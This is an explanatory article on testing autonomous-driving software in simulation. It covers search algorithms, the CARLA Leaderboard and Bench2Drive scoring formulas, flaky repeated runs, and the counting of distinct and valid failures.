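| Inputs | Nine: precipitation, fog, visibility, road shape, car speed, and the pedestrian's speed, direction and two position coordinates | Three: car speed, pedestrian speed, and how long the pedestrian waits before moving |
| Fitness functions | Three: distance from the pedestrian to the zone that the sensors cover, car speed at the closest point, certainty of detection | Two: distance from the pedestrian to the front of the car, car speed at the closest point |
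| Average time per simulation | 1.2 minutes | 19 seconds |
| Time per search | 24 hours | 300 minutes |
| Distinct failures, NSGA-II | 411 | 639 |
| Distinct failures, NSGAII-DT | 731 | 1,733 |
| Ratio | 1.8 | 2.7 |

Both experiments used PreScan, simulated 10 seconds per scenario, and used the same recombination and mutation settings. Their search times differed greatly, but each allowed roughly a thousand simulations. In the replication, Sorokin and Safin ran each algorithm 10 times because random choices make every search different.

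NSGAII-DT again found far more distinct failures than plain NSGA-II in the same time. The ratios are more informative than the counts. At 19 seconds each, only about 950 simulations fit into 300 minutes, so the figure of 1,733 failures probably combines several of the 10 runs. The researchers also counted two failures as distinct if they differed in a single input value, so some may be nearly the same scenario.

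The results on the quality of the trade-offs were less consistent. One measure was hypervolume, or how much of the space of possible scores the best scenarios cover. In both studies, NSGAII-DT started ahead, but its lead shrank. It kept some of that lead in the original study, while plain NSGA-II caught up completely in the replication.

Another measure, generational distance, is how far the scenarios found are from the best known ones. NSGAII-DT did slightly better on it throughout the original study, but plain NSGA-II was slightly better at the end of the replication.

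A third measure, Spread, describes how evenly the scenarios cover the range of trade-offs. NSGAII-DT was considerably better on it in 2018 and about equal to plain NSGA-II in 2023. However, Spread can be misleading when the algorithms return different numbers of scenarios.

The experiments differed in more than the system tested, so they don't establish that decision trees help more with valet parking than with emergency braking. Three other differences could each have moved the ratio from 1.8 to 2.7. The replication had a third as many inputs, and a plain search can cover a small space sooner, which might explain why NSGA-II caught up on hypervolume. The search also had one fewer goal, and the researchers set the failure thresholds separately for each system. The starting scenarios came from different sampling methods too, but Nejati and colleagues think this mattered little, since both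 methods produce varied sets.

Some of the changes were hard to avoid. The researchers saw little reason to vary the weather or the road shape in a confined car park, and the parking system does not output a confidence value for its pedestrian detections. Sorokin and Safin also corrected a flaw in the original fitness functions, which had accepted some cases in which the pedestrian walked into the side of the car. The new functions measured the distance to the front of the car.

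A cleaner comparison would use only what the two systems have in common. Researchers could run both algorithms on each system in the same scenario, where a pedestrian steps out on a straight, dry road. The inputs would be the car's speed, the pedestrian's speed and the moment the pedestrian steps out, and both systems would use the same two fitness functions. The collision speed that counts as serious might still have to differ between the systems, because cars drive slowly in car parks. Two systems would also be too few to show how far the advantage of NSGAII-DT extends to others.

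### Four autopilots in the same kinds of situation

Li, Sifakis and colleagues used the same method to test four driving systems: Apollo 8.0, Autoware.universe 1.0, and the built-in autopilots of CARLA 0.9.15 and LGSVL 2021.3, which mainly drive background traffic. The autopilots received the state of the traffic directly instead of camera images, so the tests covered their driving decisions but not perception.

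The situations were merging onto a main road, changing lanes, crossing a junction with a yield sign, and crossing one with traffic lights. At the yield sign, for example, the tested car has to decide whether to go or wait. Another car is approaching on the main road, and a third vehicle may be standing beyond the junction. Going is safe if two conditions hold:

- The approaching car is at least v·T away, where v is the speed limit and T is the time that the tested car needs to clear the junction.
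- The free road beyond the junction is at least as long as the tested car's braking distance from the speed it has reached by then.

For example, Apollo's acceleration limits mean that it needs about 5.4 seconds to clear a 24 m wide junction from a standstill. A car approaching at 80 km/h covers 120 m in that time. Apollo leaves the junction at about 9.3 m/s and then needs about 16 m to stop. It can therefore go safely if the approaching car is at least 120 m away and the road beyond the junction is clear for 16 m.

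The researchers placed their test cases around such limits. They chose only cases in which the car could still stop or proceed safely. Of 14,506 test cases, 3,962 (27%) ended in a collision, a broken safety rule, a blocked road or a software failure. The table shows the share of test cases with any of these defects.

| Situation | Apollo | Autoware | CARLA autopilot | LGSVL autopilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
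| Merging | 1% | 18% | 9% | 32% |
| Changing lanes | 33% | 0% | 18% | 10% |
| Crossing with a yield sign | 55% | 39% | 47% | 58% |
| Crossing with traffic lights | 28% | 17% | 0% | 100% |

No autopilot was best in every scenario. Apollo had the fewest defects in merging and the most in changing lanes. The types of defects also varied. Of Apollo's 894 lane-change defects, 667 were software failures and only 15 were collisions. A search algorithm whose fitness function rewards small distances between cars might have missed most of these defects.

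Autoware's 0% failure rate in lane changes overstates its ability, because it stayed behind the vehicle in front in all 381 test cases, even when the other lane was free. A car that never moves would get a perfect score from an oracle that checks only for collisions and broken rules. Tests of complete driving systems therefore also need to check that the car makes progress.

As in a search, the test cases cluster around difficult moments, so the percentages are not failure rates for normal driving. The number of tests also differs between autopilots. The researchers first varied the distances in steps of 40 m, then added cases wherever an autopilot switched from waiting to going. Autoware never switched in the lane-change tests, which is probably why it was tested on only 381 cases and Apollo on 2,688.

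Apollo's results also show why failures are harder to search for in some systems than in others. When Apollo changed lanes at 15 m/s, software failures were common if the approaching car started 60 to 80 m away. There were none between 85 and 150 m, but they occurred again from 160 m. A search algorithm based on the assumption that a larger gap is always safer would stop too early and miss this second group. The same assumption would save time on a system whose failures all fall within one continuous range.

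Even in this study, switching autopilots changed more than the system being tested. The LGSVL autopilot ran in a separate test framework, while the other three ran in CARLA. The approaching car also had an autopilot and could react, and in some of Apollo's merging tests it slowed down and let the tested car in. A different autopilot may therefore also have changed the surrounding traffic.

The test cases also depended on the autopilot, because the researchers calculated the limits from each autopilot's acceleration and braking. From 15 m/s, Apollo needs 31.7 m to stop and CARLA's autopilot only 15.8 m, so CARLA's autopilot would have had an easier test if both had faced the same distances. Identical distances are suitable for comparing how safe the cars are in a given situation, provided that their simulated brakes are realistic, but adjusted distances are better for comparing how well the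 software makes decisions with the car it has. Li, Sifakis and colleagues warn that some of the autopilots assume unrealistically strong acceleration or braking, which limits how useful their test results are.

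## Using benchmarks that score driving systems

Li, Sifakis and colleagues had to prepare maps and write a bridge program before they could compare four autopilots. A benchmark saves much of this work. It provides a fixed set of driving tasks, a standard connection for the driving software and one scoring rule, so different teams run the same test. The two best-known benchmarks for closed-loop driving in CARLA are the CARLA Leaderboard and Bench2Drive.

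### The CARLA Leaderboard

The Leaderboard tests a driving system on long routes through virtual towns, in daylight, rain, fog or darkness. The system receives each route as a list of points, which can be hundreds of metres apart, with instructions such as "turn left at the next intersection". Along the way it meets scripted hazards, such as a merge into moving traffic or an emergency vehicle that needs room.

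CARLA's *Get started with Leaderboard 2.1* lists 90 public routes for training (780.6 km), 20 for validation (247.6 km) and 20 for testing (205.9 km). The official evaluation uses secret routes. Teams can submit their software up to 20 times a month, and CARLA runs every submission on the same type of cloud machine.

Entrants choose between two tracks. In the sensor track, the car may carry up to eight cameras, two lidars, four radars, a satellite-positioning receiver, an inertial measurement unit and a speedometer. The map track adds a detailed OpenDRIVE map. Teams may not use the simulator's own record of where everything is, and CARLA's organizers ban those that do.

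### How the driving score works

The driving score for a route is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by an infraction penalty between 0 and 1. The overall score is the average across routes. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* gives the penalty now in force:

P = 1 / (1 + Σ cⱼnⱼ)

Here nⱼ is the number of infractions of type j, and cⱼ is the coefficient for that type. The previous version instead multiplied together one factor per infraction, as CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* describes.

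| Infraction | Coefficient in version 2.1 (added) | Factor in version 2.0 (multiplied) |
|---|---|---|
| Collision with a pedestrian | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Collision with a vehicle | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Collision with a static object | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Running a red light | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Not yielding to an emergency vehicle | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Running a stop sign | 0.25 | 0.80 |

Driving too slowly or getting stuck in a scenario also lowers the score. Any stretch the car drives off-road does not count as completed. The run ends early if the car strays more than 30 m from its route or does nothing for 180 simulated seconds.

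A car that completes 90% of a route, hits one vehicle and runs one red light scores 90 / (1 + 0.70 + 0.40) = 42.9. Under the older rule, it would have scored 90 × 0.60 × 0.70 = 37.8.

A single infraction lowers the score by nearly the same amount under both rules. For one vehicle collision, the new rule multiplies the score by 1/1.7, or 0.59, and the old rule multiplied it by 0.60. The difference between the rules grows as infractions add up. The next table shows the score of a car that hits one vehicle in every fifth of its route.

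| Route completed | Version 2.0 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12.0 | 11.8 |
| 40% | 14.4 | 16.7 |
| 60% | 13.0 | 19.4 |
| 80% | 10.4 | 21.1 |
| 100% | 7.8 | 22.2 |

Under the older rule, this car would have nearly doubled its score by stopping after 40% of the route. Teams had noticed this and tuned their software to stop at the best moment, so CARLA changed the formula in March 2025. A car with a steady collision rate now always gains by driving on, but stopping can still give a higher score if the danger lies ahead. A car that has covered 90% of a route without an infraction has 90 points, and if it finishes the route but hits a pedestrian in the last 10%, its score drops to 50.

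CARLA advises against comparing scores from the two versions. The sample result file on CARLA's page is also a poor guide to implementing the formula, because it shows a penalty of 0.8 for a run with one red-light violation, while the formula gives 0.71.

### Bench2Drive

A low score on a 12 km route with many hazards does not show which hazards the system handles badly. *Bench2Drive* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2024) therefore splits the test into 220 short routes covering 44 types of hazard. Each route is about 150 m long and contains one hazard. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (2024) lists the five groups of results: merging, overtaking, emergency braking, giving way and traffic signs.

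Bench2Drive's main measures are the driving score and the success rate, which is the share of routes the car completes without any infraction. The driving score still uses the older multiplying rule, except that it leaves out slow driving, which Bench2Drive reports separately as "efficiency".

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a driving system called Hydra-NeXt that scores 65.89 with the slow-driving penalty and 73.86 under Bench2Drive's own protocol, which omits the penalty and allows more time. "Driving score" can refer to at least three different calculations, so a study needs to state which one it used.

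### Benchmarks based on recorded drives

Other benchmarks use recordings of real traffic instead of a modelled town. The cameras recorded only what was visible from the recording car's path, so if the system under test chooses a different path, there are no images of what it would see next.

nuPlan avoids the problem by testing only the planner. It gives the planner the positions of other road users instead of images. The planner's decisions do affect where the car is at the next step, so that part of the loop is closed, but perception is not in it.

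NAVSIM keeps the real images but omits most of the feedback. The system sees the recorded images once and plans a path for the next four seconds. NAVSIM then computes what would happen if the car followed this plan while all other road users moved as they did in the recording. The second version adds restarts from shifted positions to test whether the system would recover from an error. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) points out that the system still never revises a plan while the car is following it.

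NAVSIM's original score is

NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 2·C + 5·EP) / 12

where NC stands for no at-fault collision, DAC for staying on the drivable area, TTC for time to collision, C for comfort and EP for progress along the route. A plan with full marks except for a progress value of 0.8 scores 11/12, or 0.92. If the same plan makes the car drive into another vehicle, NC is 0 and so is the whole score. In the CARLA Leaderboard, a car that hits one vehicle keeps 59% of its points.

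### The best scores of 2026

In mid-2026, AlignDrive led *Bench2Drive*'s public score table with 89.07 points. By November, *ROSE-Drive* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had reached 97.71, slightly more than the 97.02 of PDM-Lite, an expert program that reads the true state of the traffic from the simulator. *ROSE-Drive* builds on an existing end-to-end model, AutoMoT, adding separately programmed driving skills, a small vision-language model that suggests when to use them, and a safety filter.

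Huang and colleagues improved the skills by studying runs on some of the benchmark's routes. On the routes they held out, AutoMoT alone already scored 97.63, which left almost no room for improvement, and the full system scored 97.91. Bench2Drive's newer set of 220 routes, version 0.0.4, provides better evidence, because the full system raised the score on held-out routes there from 87.16 to 98.43.

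Long routes are still much harder. On Longest6, a set of 36 routes that Huang and colleagues never used for development, AutoMoT scored 25 alone and 52 with the full system, although the car completed 91% of the distance. Part of the reason is that long routes contain many hazards. The full system passes about 93% of Bench2Drive's single-hazard routes. If failures are independent, it would get through ten such hazards without an infraction only about half the time (0.93¹⁰ ≈ 0.48).

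The official Leaderboard's validation routes seem to be even harder. Wizwand's *Autonomous Driving on CARLA Town 13 Leaderboard 2.1 (val)*, a second-hand collection of results, lists about 4.4 points for TransFuser++, which scores 84.21 on Bench2Drive.

### Overfitting and changing rankings

*Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* describes Bench2Drive as a kind of training benchmark, because the systems it tests have seen the test towns during training. A high score may therefore partly reflect memory. To measure how much, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) built 100 pairs of routes in CARLA for *Fail2Drive*. The routes in each pair have the same location and traffic, but the second contains something unfamiliar, such as an animal instead of a pedestrian or hay bales across the road.

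Seven trained systems lost 22.8% of their success rate on average. The table shows the four that did best on the familiar routes.

| System | Bench2Drive driving score | Success on familiar routes | Success on changed routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlanT 2.0 (receives true positions) | 92.4 | 85.0% | 58.0% |
| HiP-AD | 86.8 | 70.7% | 56.7% |
| SimLingo | 85.1 | 79.3% | 55.0% |
| TransFuser++ | 84.2 | 78.5% | 61.1% |

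TransFuser++ has the lowest Bench2Drive score of the four systems but the highest success rate on the changed routes. In the most extreme case, a wall blocked the road, usually with a picture of a road printed on it, and all four systems fell from near-perfect results to zero. This included TransFuser++, even though its lidar measures the distance to a wall regardless of what is printed on it. PlanT 2.0 also did badly when vehicles or hay bales blocked the whole road, although it received their exact positions. These systems had apparently learned CARLA's usual hazards rather than the general idea of a blocked road. Since Fail2Drive also runs in CARLA, it can't show how much their scores would drop in a different simulator.

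Even new routes with the same types of hazard can change a ranking. In Huang and colleagues' results, AutoMoT leads SimLingo and TransFuser++ by more than four points on version 0.0.3 of Bench2Drive, but trails both by more than two on version 0.0.4. Some of this may be noise, since Wang and colleagues put the variation between runs of the same model at about 5 points. That is also more than the gap between HiP-AD and TransFuser++ in the table.

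Wang and colleagues also compared NAVSIM with Bench2Drive, using published scores of eight systems. The two rankings are similar, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 would mean identical order). They differ most for SafeDrive, which is third on NAVSIM and fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute this to cautious driving, which brings penalties for slowness and for running out of time. But the scores they used follow Bench2Drive's protocol, which leaves out the penalty for slowness, so only the penalty for timeouts could have lowered SafeDrive's score in the way they describe.

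A benchmark's own software sometimes does part of the driving. Many end-to-end systems output a planned path, and a controller supplied with Bench2Drive turns it into steering. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found that this controller often ignores the planned path and steers towards the next point on the route. When they disabled this behaviour on a subset of ten routes, UniAD's score fell from 53.42 to 19.76, while VAD's stayed at about 52. A dummy system that ignored its sensors and followed the route points at 5 m/s scored 48.57. If a testing algorithm finds few steering failures in UniAD, the reason may be the controller rather than the paths UniAD plans.

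Bench2Drive's comfort score has a similar flaw. Across eight systems, it correlated at 0.97 with the time that the car spent standing still.

### Using these benchmarks to compare testing algorithms

Researchers comparing testing algorithms can reuse much of this material. Thinklab-SJTU's *Bench2DriveZoo V0.0.4* provides trained driving models ready for closed-loop runs. Every Leaderboard entry receives sensor data and returns a driving command at each time step, so a tester can swap driving systems without rewriting the rest of the code. The software also includes oracles that record the type and location of each infraction. Fail2Drive adds a toolbox for building new scenarios and a rule-based expert driver that shows whether a scenario can be solved. The expert driver is useful because an unavoidable crash is not evidence of a fault.

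But the benchmarks' scenarios are fixed scripts, so a testing algorithm has nothing to vary. NSGA-II and random sampling would both run the same 220 routes.

The Leaderboard lets users edit and add routes for training and validation, so a tester can turn a script into a search problem. They would have to choose which parameters may vary, such as when a pedestrian steps out, and set their limits. They would also need a new fitness function, because every completed run without infractions gets a driving score of 100, however close it came to a collision.

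The case for searching gets stronger as driving systems improve. Huang and colleagues' best system failed on only 16 of the 220 routes in version 0.0.3, and rerunning the same scripts is unlikely to reveal many new kinds of failure.

But benchmark designers have a good reason to keep the scripts fixed. According to CARLA, the Leaderboard is meant to make evaluation fair and reproducible, which requires every system to face the same tasks. If a search created new scenarios for each system, a system might score well only because the search failed to find scenarios it handles badly.

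Researchers can combine the two approaches by first searching for scenarios that cause failures, then testing every system on that fixed set. The set is biased against the system targeted in the search, so researchers should either search against several systems or leave the targeted one out of the ranking.

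## Handling runs that give different results

A driving system can pass a scenario and then fail it with the same software, road and traffic settings. *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Amini, Naseri and Nejati, 2023) measures how often this happens and includes a pair of CARLA runs in which the car avoided a bicycle the first time and hit it the second. A tester who runs each scenario only once can't tell whether a failure would happen every time or almost never.

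### Why identical scenarios diverge

Repeated runs of the same simulated drive can give different results because graphics, physics, traffic and the driving software often run at the same time, and the order of their calculations can change. By default, the CARLA server runs as fast as it can without waiting for the driving software, according to CARLA's *Synchrony and time-step*. If the computer is busy, a braking command may arrive one step later. At 50 km/h, a car covers 0.7 m in a step of 0.05 s, so this delay can turn a near miss into a collision.

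Runs can also differ because messages between programs arrive late or get lost, leaving the driving system to act on old information. *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* used 20 repeats because messages were lost in Pro-SiVIC.

The graphics load can also change the physics. Many game engines set the length of the next physics step to the time the last frame took, so a slow frame leads to a longer step and slightly different positions. Rounding errors don't make results differ if they are the same in every run, but parallel processors may add numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding.

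Some randomness is deliberate. Background drivers may choose their actions at random, and both CARLA and BeamNG add noise to camera images. The driving system can be random too. In *Analyzing the Impact of Simulation Fidelity on the Evaluation of Autonomous Driving* (2026), 30 repeats of the same run gave different results even without sensor noise. The researchers attribute this to the timing of the ROS 2 programs and to a solver in the car's controller that does not always return the same answer.

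*On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues, 2021) measured how much the simulator alone varies between runs by leaving out the driving system. Cars and pedestrians followed fixed routes at a junction in CARLA, with a fixed time step, and each test ran 1,000 times. The standard deviation in position, taken at the moment it was largest, reached 59 cm in a test where a car hit a pedestrian. It stayed below 1 cm when the processor and graphics card were at most 75% busy and the analysis excluded everything after a collision.

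Large deviations can be rare. In an early test by Chance and colleagues, 997 of 1,000 runs were practically identical and three were off by more than about 10 cm. At that rate, 100 runs would have a 74% chance (0.997¹⁰⁰) of showing no such deviation.

### How common flaky results are

Amini and colleagues ran random scenarios ten times each in five set-ups and called a scenario flaky if it passed in some runs and failed in others. They had fixed the random seeds they could control and made the simulators wait for the driving software. Four set-ups used a small town with other vehicles and had four separate pass/fail rules: staying in lane, keeping clear of vehicles, keeping clear of static objects, and reaching the destination. The fifth used an empty single-lane road and only the lane rule.

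In *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin (2025) cut CARLA Leaderboard routes into 128 scenarios and ran each one ten times. They then used Bench2Drive's 220 routes in a larger study, *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*.

| Study | Simulator and driving system | Scenarios | Flaky |
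|---|---|---|---|
| Amini and colleagues | CARLA, built-in autopilot | 1,000 | 4–16%, depending on the rule |
| Amini and colleagues | CARLA, Pylot (modular) | 1,000 | 0–6% |
| Amini and colleagues | CARLA, TransFuser (end-to-end) | 100 | 0–40% |
| Amini and colleagues | BeamNG, built-in AI, town | 1,000 | 23–74% |
| Amini and colleagues | BeamNG, built-in AI, single-lane road | 1,000 | 1% |
| Osikowicz and colleagues, first study | CARLA, TransFuser++ | 128 | 31% |
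| Osikowicz and colleagues, first study | MetaDrive, built-in driving policy | 200 | 0% |
| Osikowicz and colleagues, second study | CARLA, TransFuser++ | 220 | 44% |
| Osikowicz and colleagues, second study | MetaDrive, built-in driving policy | 1,000 | 0.3% |

It makes little sense to quote one flaky rate for a simulator. In the two BeamNG rows, the same simulator and driving system gave 1% on an empty road and far more in a town. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022), an earlier study of lane keeping, found 1% to 5%, which fits the low rate on simple roads.

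Amini and colleagues suspect that end-to-end systems are more sensitive to small image changes, and that Pylot's separate controller smooths these changes out. The evidence is mixed. TransFuser's results for staying in its lane were far flakier than Pylot's (40% against 1%), but its results for keeping clear of other vehicles were slightly less flaky (4% against 6%). TransFuser also ran only 100 scenarios.

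Osikowicz and colleagues count a scenario as flaky if the number of violations changes at all between runs, so their figures are not directly comparable. A car that collides once in the first run and twice in the second fails both times, but the scenario still counts as flaky. In the flakiest scenario of the first study, the car drove through a street barrier in every run, while CARLA reported anywhere from zero to five collisions. The researchers suspect a bug in the collision sensor.

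In the second study, sensor data or driving commands differed between runs in all 220 CARLA scenarios, usually within the first three sensor readings. Osikowicz and colleagues therefore suspect that the cause is how CARLA sets up a scenario. Even so, 124 scenarios produced the same violations in all ten runs. Testers can get stable verdicts without identical runs, especially for rules such as stopping at stop signs, where violation counts never varied. Counts of vehicle collisions and slow driving varied most.

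### How flakiness misleads a search

A search algorithm keeps the scenarios that look most dangerous, so it tends to select runs in which noise made a scenario look worse than it is. Suppose 50 equally safe scenarios each have a 2% chance of a glitch that looks like a collision. The chance that at least one shows a collision is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. If one does, the algorithm ranks it first and uses it as a parent for new scenarios.

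NSGA-II can make this worse because old scenarios compete with new ones using their old scores. One lucky score can keep a harmless scenario in the population for many rounds. The algorithm also sometimes drops a dangerous scenario because it happened to pass. Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, warn that a search on one simulator can evolve flaky tests.

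Rerunning the surviving scenarios in each round corrects many of these scores, but with a population of 50 it doubles the number of runs per round. Testers should at least rerun the final set and report only the new results, since the search selected the old results for looking bad.

Amini and colleagues measured the effect with random search. One version ran each scenario once, and the other ran it ten times and kept the worst score. With Pylot, the single-run version found 19 scenarios in which the car came too close to another vehicle, and the ten-run version found 66. Both tried 1,000 scenarios, so the ten-run version needed ten times as many simulations.

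Some of their other counts are hard to reconcile. With CARLA's autopilot, 645 of 1,000 scenarios broke the same distance rule at least once in ten runs, yet the single-run search found none. It should have found about 65 even if each of those scenarios failed only one run in ten. In the BeamNG town, 744 scenarios were flaky under this rule, so each passed at least once in ten runs. A single-run search should find at most about 670 failures, but it found 712. The 74% in the table may therefore include scenarios that failed every time.

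Amini and colleagues argue that flakiness changes the absolute numbers in earlier studies but not the comparisons between algorithms, because researchers usually repeat whole searches. That holds if noise affects both algorithms equally, but an algorithm that tends to select flaky scenarios would still look better than it is.

### Reducing and measuring the variation

Before the main experiment, a tester can take five steps:

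1. **Fix the settings.** Use fixed seeds, a fixed step size and the same vehicle models in every run. Run in synchronous mode, in which the simulator waits for a signal before each step. According to CARLA (2020), the program that drives its background traffic repeats its behaviour exactly if it has a seed, but only in synchronous mode.
2. **Start every run from a clean state.** In MetaDrive, Osikowicz and colleagues found that the environment did not reset properly between scenarios until they reinitialised it explicitly.
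3. **Keep the computer's load steady.** Running several copies of CARLA on one machine may push the load above the level at which results stay stable. The pilot should use as many copies as the main experiment.
4. **Run a pilot set.** Osikowicz and colleagues recommend at least 30 scenarios with ten runs each. At five minutes a run, this takes 25 hours.
5. **Choose the number of repeats and the rule for the verdict,** and publish both with the results.

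By default, CARLA divides each simulation step into at most ten physics steps of up to 0.01 s, so a simulation step longer than 0.1 s would leave the physics out of sync. BeamNG has a deterministic mode that computes a fixed amount of physics for each graphics frame, but other sources of randomness remain, according to BeamNG's *Deterministic Mode*.

A pilot of this size gives only a rough estimate. If none of the 30 scenarios is flaky, up to about 10% of all scenarios could still be. Ten runs can also miss rare failures, since a scenario that fails 5% of the time has a 60% chance of passing all ten. If a scenario fails three times in ten, the 95% confidence interval for its true failure rate is about 7% to 65%.

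### Choosing a rule for the verdict

Suppose that a car hits a pedestrian in 30% of runs of the same scenario, and that the runs are independent. A single run has a 30% chance of revealing the failure. If the tester runs the scenario three times and counts any failure, the chance is 1 − 0.7³, or 65.7%. If the tester requires at least two of the three runs to fail, the chance is 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³, or only 21.6%.

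The table gives the chance that a tester records a failure under each rule.

| True failure rate | One run | Any failure in three | Majority of three | Any failure in ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 5.9% | 0.1% | 18.3% |
| 30% | 30% | 65.7% | 21.6% | 97.2% |
| 50% | 50% | 87.5% | 50% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 90% | 99.9% | 97.2% | over 99.9% |

The any-failure rule makes sense when a failure could be a real danger and someone will examine it. A car that hits a pedestrian three times in ten is not safe, but a majority vote would usually pass it. More repeats make the majority rule worse here, because a majority vote over nine runs catches the failure only 9.9% of the time. A tester using the any-failure rule needs nine runs to catch it with 95% probability.

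But the any-failure rule also counts glitches as failures. If 1,000 safe scenarios each have a 2% chance of a glitch per run, the rule will wrongly flag about 183 of them after ten runs of each. A majority rule is better for questions about typical behaviour, such as whether a software update has broken a scenario that used to pass reliably. It is also better for finding failures that developers can easily reproduce.

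The failure rate is more informative than either verdict for comparing algorithms or driving systems. Reporting "failed 3 of 10 runs" lets readers apply their own rule. A count of failures means little without the number of repeats, because the same scenario can have a 30%, 66% or 97% chance of entering the count depending on how many times it is run.

Repeats also use time that could go to new scenarios. Suppose a tester has time for 180 runs, and a fifth of scenarios each fail in 30% of their runs while the rest never fail. Running 180 scenarios once each would catch about 11 failing ones on average. Running 60 scenarios three times each would catch about 8, and running 18 scenarios ten times each would catch 3 or 4.

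If the aim is to discover failures, it is usually better to run many scenarios once and then repeat those that failed or came close. The near misses are included because rerunning only the failures would remove false alarms but wouldn't find any failures the first run missed. A guided search may need repeats earlier, since it uses the scores to decide what to try next.

### Predicting which scenarios are flaky

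Testers could run fewer repeats if they knew in advance which scenarios were stable. Amini and colleagues trained classifiers to predict whether a scenario was flaky from its parameters and the scores of its first run. They counted a scenario as flaky if its score varied noticeably between runs, whether or not the verdict changed. The best classifiers recognised 93% of flaky scenarios for CARLA's autopilot and for BeamNG, and 76% for Pylot.

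They then used the classifiers to decide when to stop repeating a test. This took 56% to 64% fewer simulations than running every test ten times, but the search found slightly less extreme scores.

Training reduces the benefit because each set-up needed 10,000 simulations (1,000 scenarios with ten runs each). At the reported rate, a tester would save that many simulations only after another 1,600 to 1,800 scenarios. Amini and colleagues also trained a separate classifier for each pair of simulator and driving system, because they expected the causes of flakiness to differ. A new version of either may need new training data.

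A simpler method is to run every scenario twice and keep rerunning it only while the scores differ by more than a set limit. Compared with this method, the classifier saved 3,760 simulations per 1,000 scenarios for Pylot and 903 for CARLA's autopilot, but needed 243 more for BeamNG. The classifier is therefore most attractive for a long campaign with slow simulations and a stable set-up. For a single comparison, the simpler method is probably enough.

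### Simulator noise and real variability

Discarding all flaky scenarios, as the 2022 lane-keeping study did, is easy but can hide real failures. Amini and colleagues watched videos of 40 flaky CARLA scenarios. Only one showed something physically impossible, with the streets disappearing from under the car. In 11, a vehicle became unstable, for example by spinning around, which the researchers blame on the simulator. The other 28 showed plausible driving with small differences, such as a car that sometimes failed to move off after a red light.

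A tester can locate the cause by testing the driving system and the simulator separately. If the driving system gives different commands for the same recorded sensor data, the system itself is random. Amini and colleagues found no such variation in the neural networks of Pylot and TransFuser. If the car's path varies even when it follows fixed commands, the simulator is a source of the variation. If both are stable alone, the likely cause is the timing between them.

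Variation in the driving system is part of what the test should measure. A planner that picks among routes at random will do so on the road too, and fixing its seed would show only one of its possible behaviours. Testers should run such a system with several recorded seeds and report how often it fails. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (Valle, Ali and Arrieta, 2026) describes a similar case, a lift-control system whose simulator was deterministic but whose software assigned lifts with a randomised algorithm.

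Timing is harder to classify because a physical car also has delays, though those on an overloaded desktop computer may be very different from those on the car's own hardware. Lambertenghi and colleagues separate flakiness from the reality gap for the related reason that a simulator can produce the same wrong result every time.

Even a failure triggered by simulator noise can be informative. If moving another car a few centimetres turns a near miss into a crash, the driving system has little safety margin, and car positions in real traffic vary by more than that.

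Developers still need to reproduce a flaky failure before they can fix it. Valle and colleagues removed parts of failing tests and reran the rest to see whether the failure persisted. The shortened tests often reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals because they left out events that added randomness. The experiments used lifts, a small wheeled robot and a robot arm, so we don't yet know how well the method works for road traffic.

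## Measuring which testing algorithm is better

The simplest way to compare two testing algorithms is to run them for the same amount of time and count the failures each one finds. NSGAII-DT found more failures than plain NSGA-II in both emergency braking and valet parking, but it found better trade-offs in only one of the two. This led Nejati and colleagues to examine the measures used for such comparisons, and they found problems with most of them.

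### Counting distinct failures

Once a search has found one failure, it can produce many near-copies by changing the inputs slightly. Researchers therefore try to count only distinct failures. The NSGAII-DT experiments treated two failures as distinct if they differed in at least one input, but this rule can still inflate the count. For example, if a scene has two pedestrians and the car hits the nearer one, every small move of the other pedestrian adds a "new" failure.

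Zhong and colleagues proposed a stricter rule in 2021. Two failures count as distinct only if a minimum number of inputs differ, and continuous inputs such as speed must differ by more than a threshold. The tester chooses both numbers, and the count depends on them. For example, three failures that differ only in the car's speed (30.0, 30.8 and 31.6 km/h) count as three distinct failures with a threshold of 0.5 km/h, but as one with a threshold of 2 km/h. With a threshold of 1 km/h, the count is two if the program starts with 30.0, because it also keeps 31.6, but only one if it starts with 30.8. Nejati and colleagues add that suitable thresholds vary between systems, which makes results hard to replicate.

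Clustering groups failures by what happened during the run instead of by the inputs. In *SimFusion*, Sorokin and colleagues described each failing run by features such as the smallest distance, the shortest time to collision and the hardest braking, then grouped similar runs with HDBSCAN, a clustering program. This avoids a fixed distance threshold, but the tester still chooses the features and the minimum cluster size, which they set at three failures for one driving system and six for the other. They also clustered the failures of all the testing algorithms together, so adding another algorithm could change every algorithm's score.

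### Checking that failures are valid

A collision is evidence of a fault only if the system was supposed to handle the scenario. Most driver-assistance functions have preconditions, such as a maximum speed. If the testing algorithm is allowed to choose higher speeds, it can find hundreds of collisions that reveal no fault in the software. Nejati and colleagues therefore recommend choosing input ranges that satisfy the preconditions.

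The fitness function and the oracle can also count invalid failures as valid, such as the collisions in the PreScan study in which pedestrians walked into the side of the car. Better brakes could not have prevented those collisions, and a search that gives them good scores will produce more of them.

Even a typing error can create false failures. In 2020, a team that included some of Nejati's co-authors tested a model of cars chasing each other and accidentally swapped two variables in one safety rule. Their tool reported a violation on its first simulation in all 50 attempts. After the team corrected the rule and the length of the simulation, the tool found none in 50 attempts.

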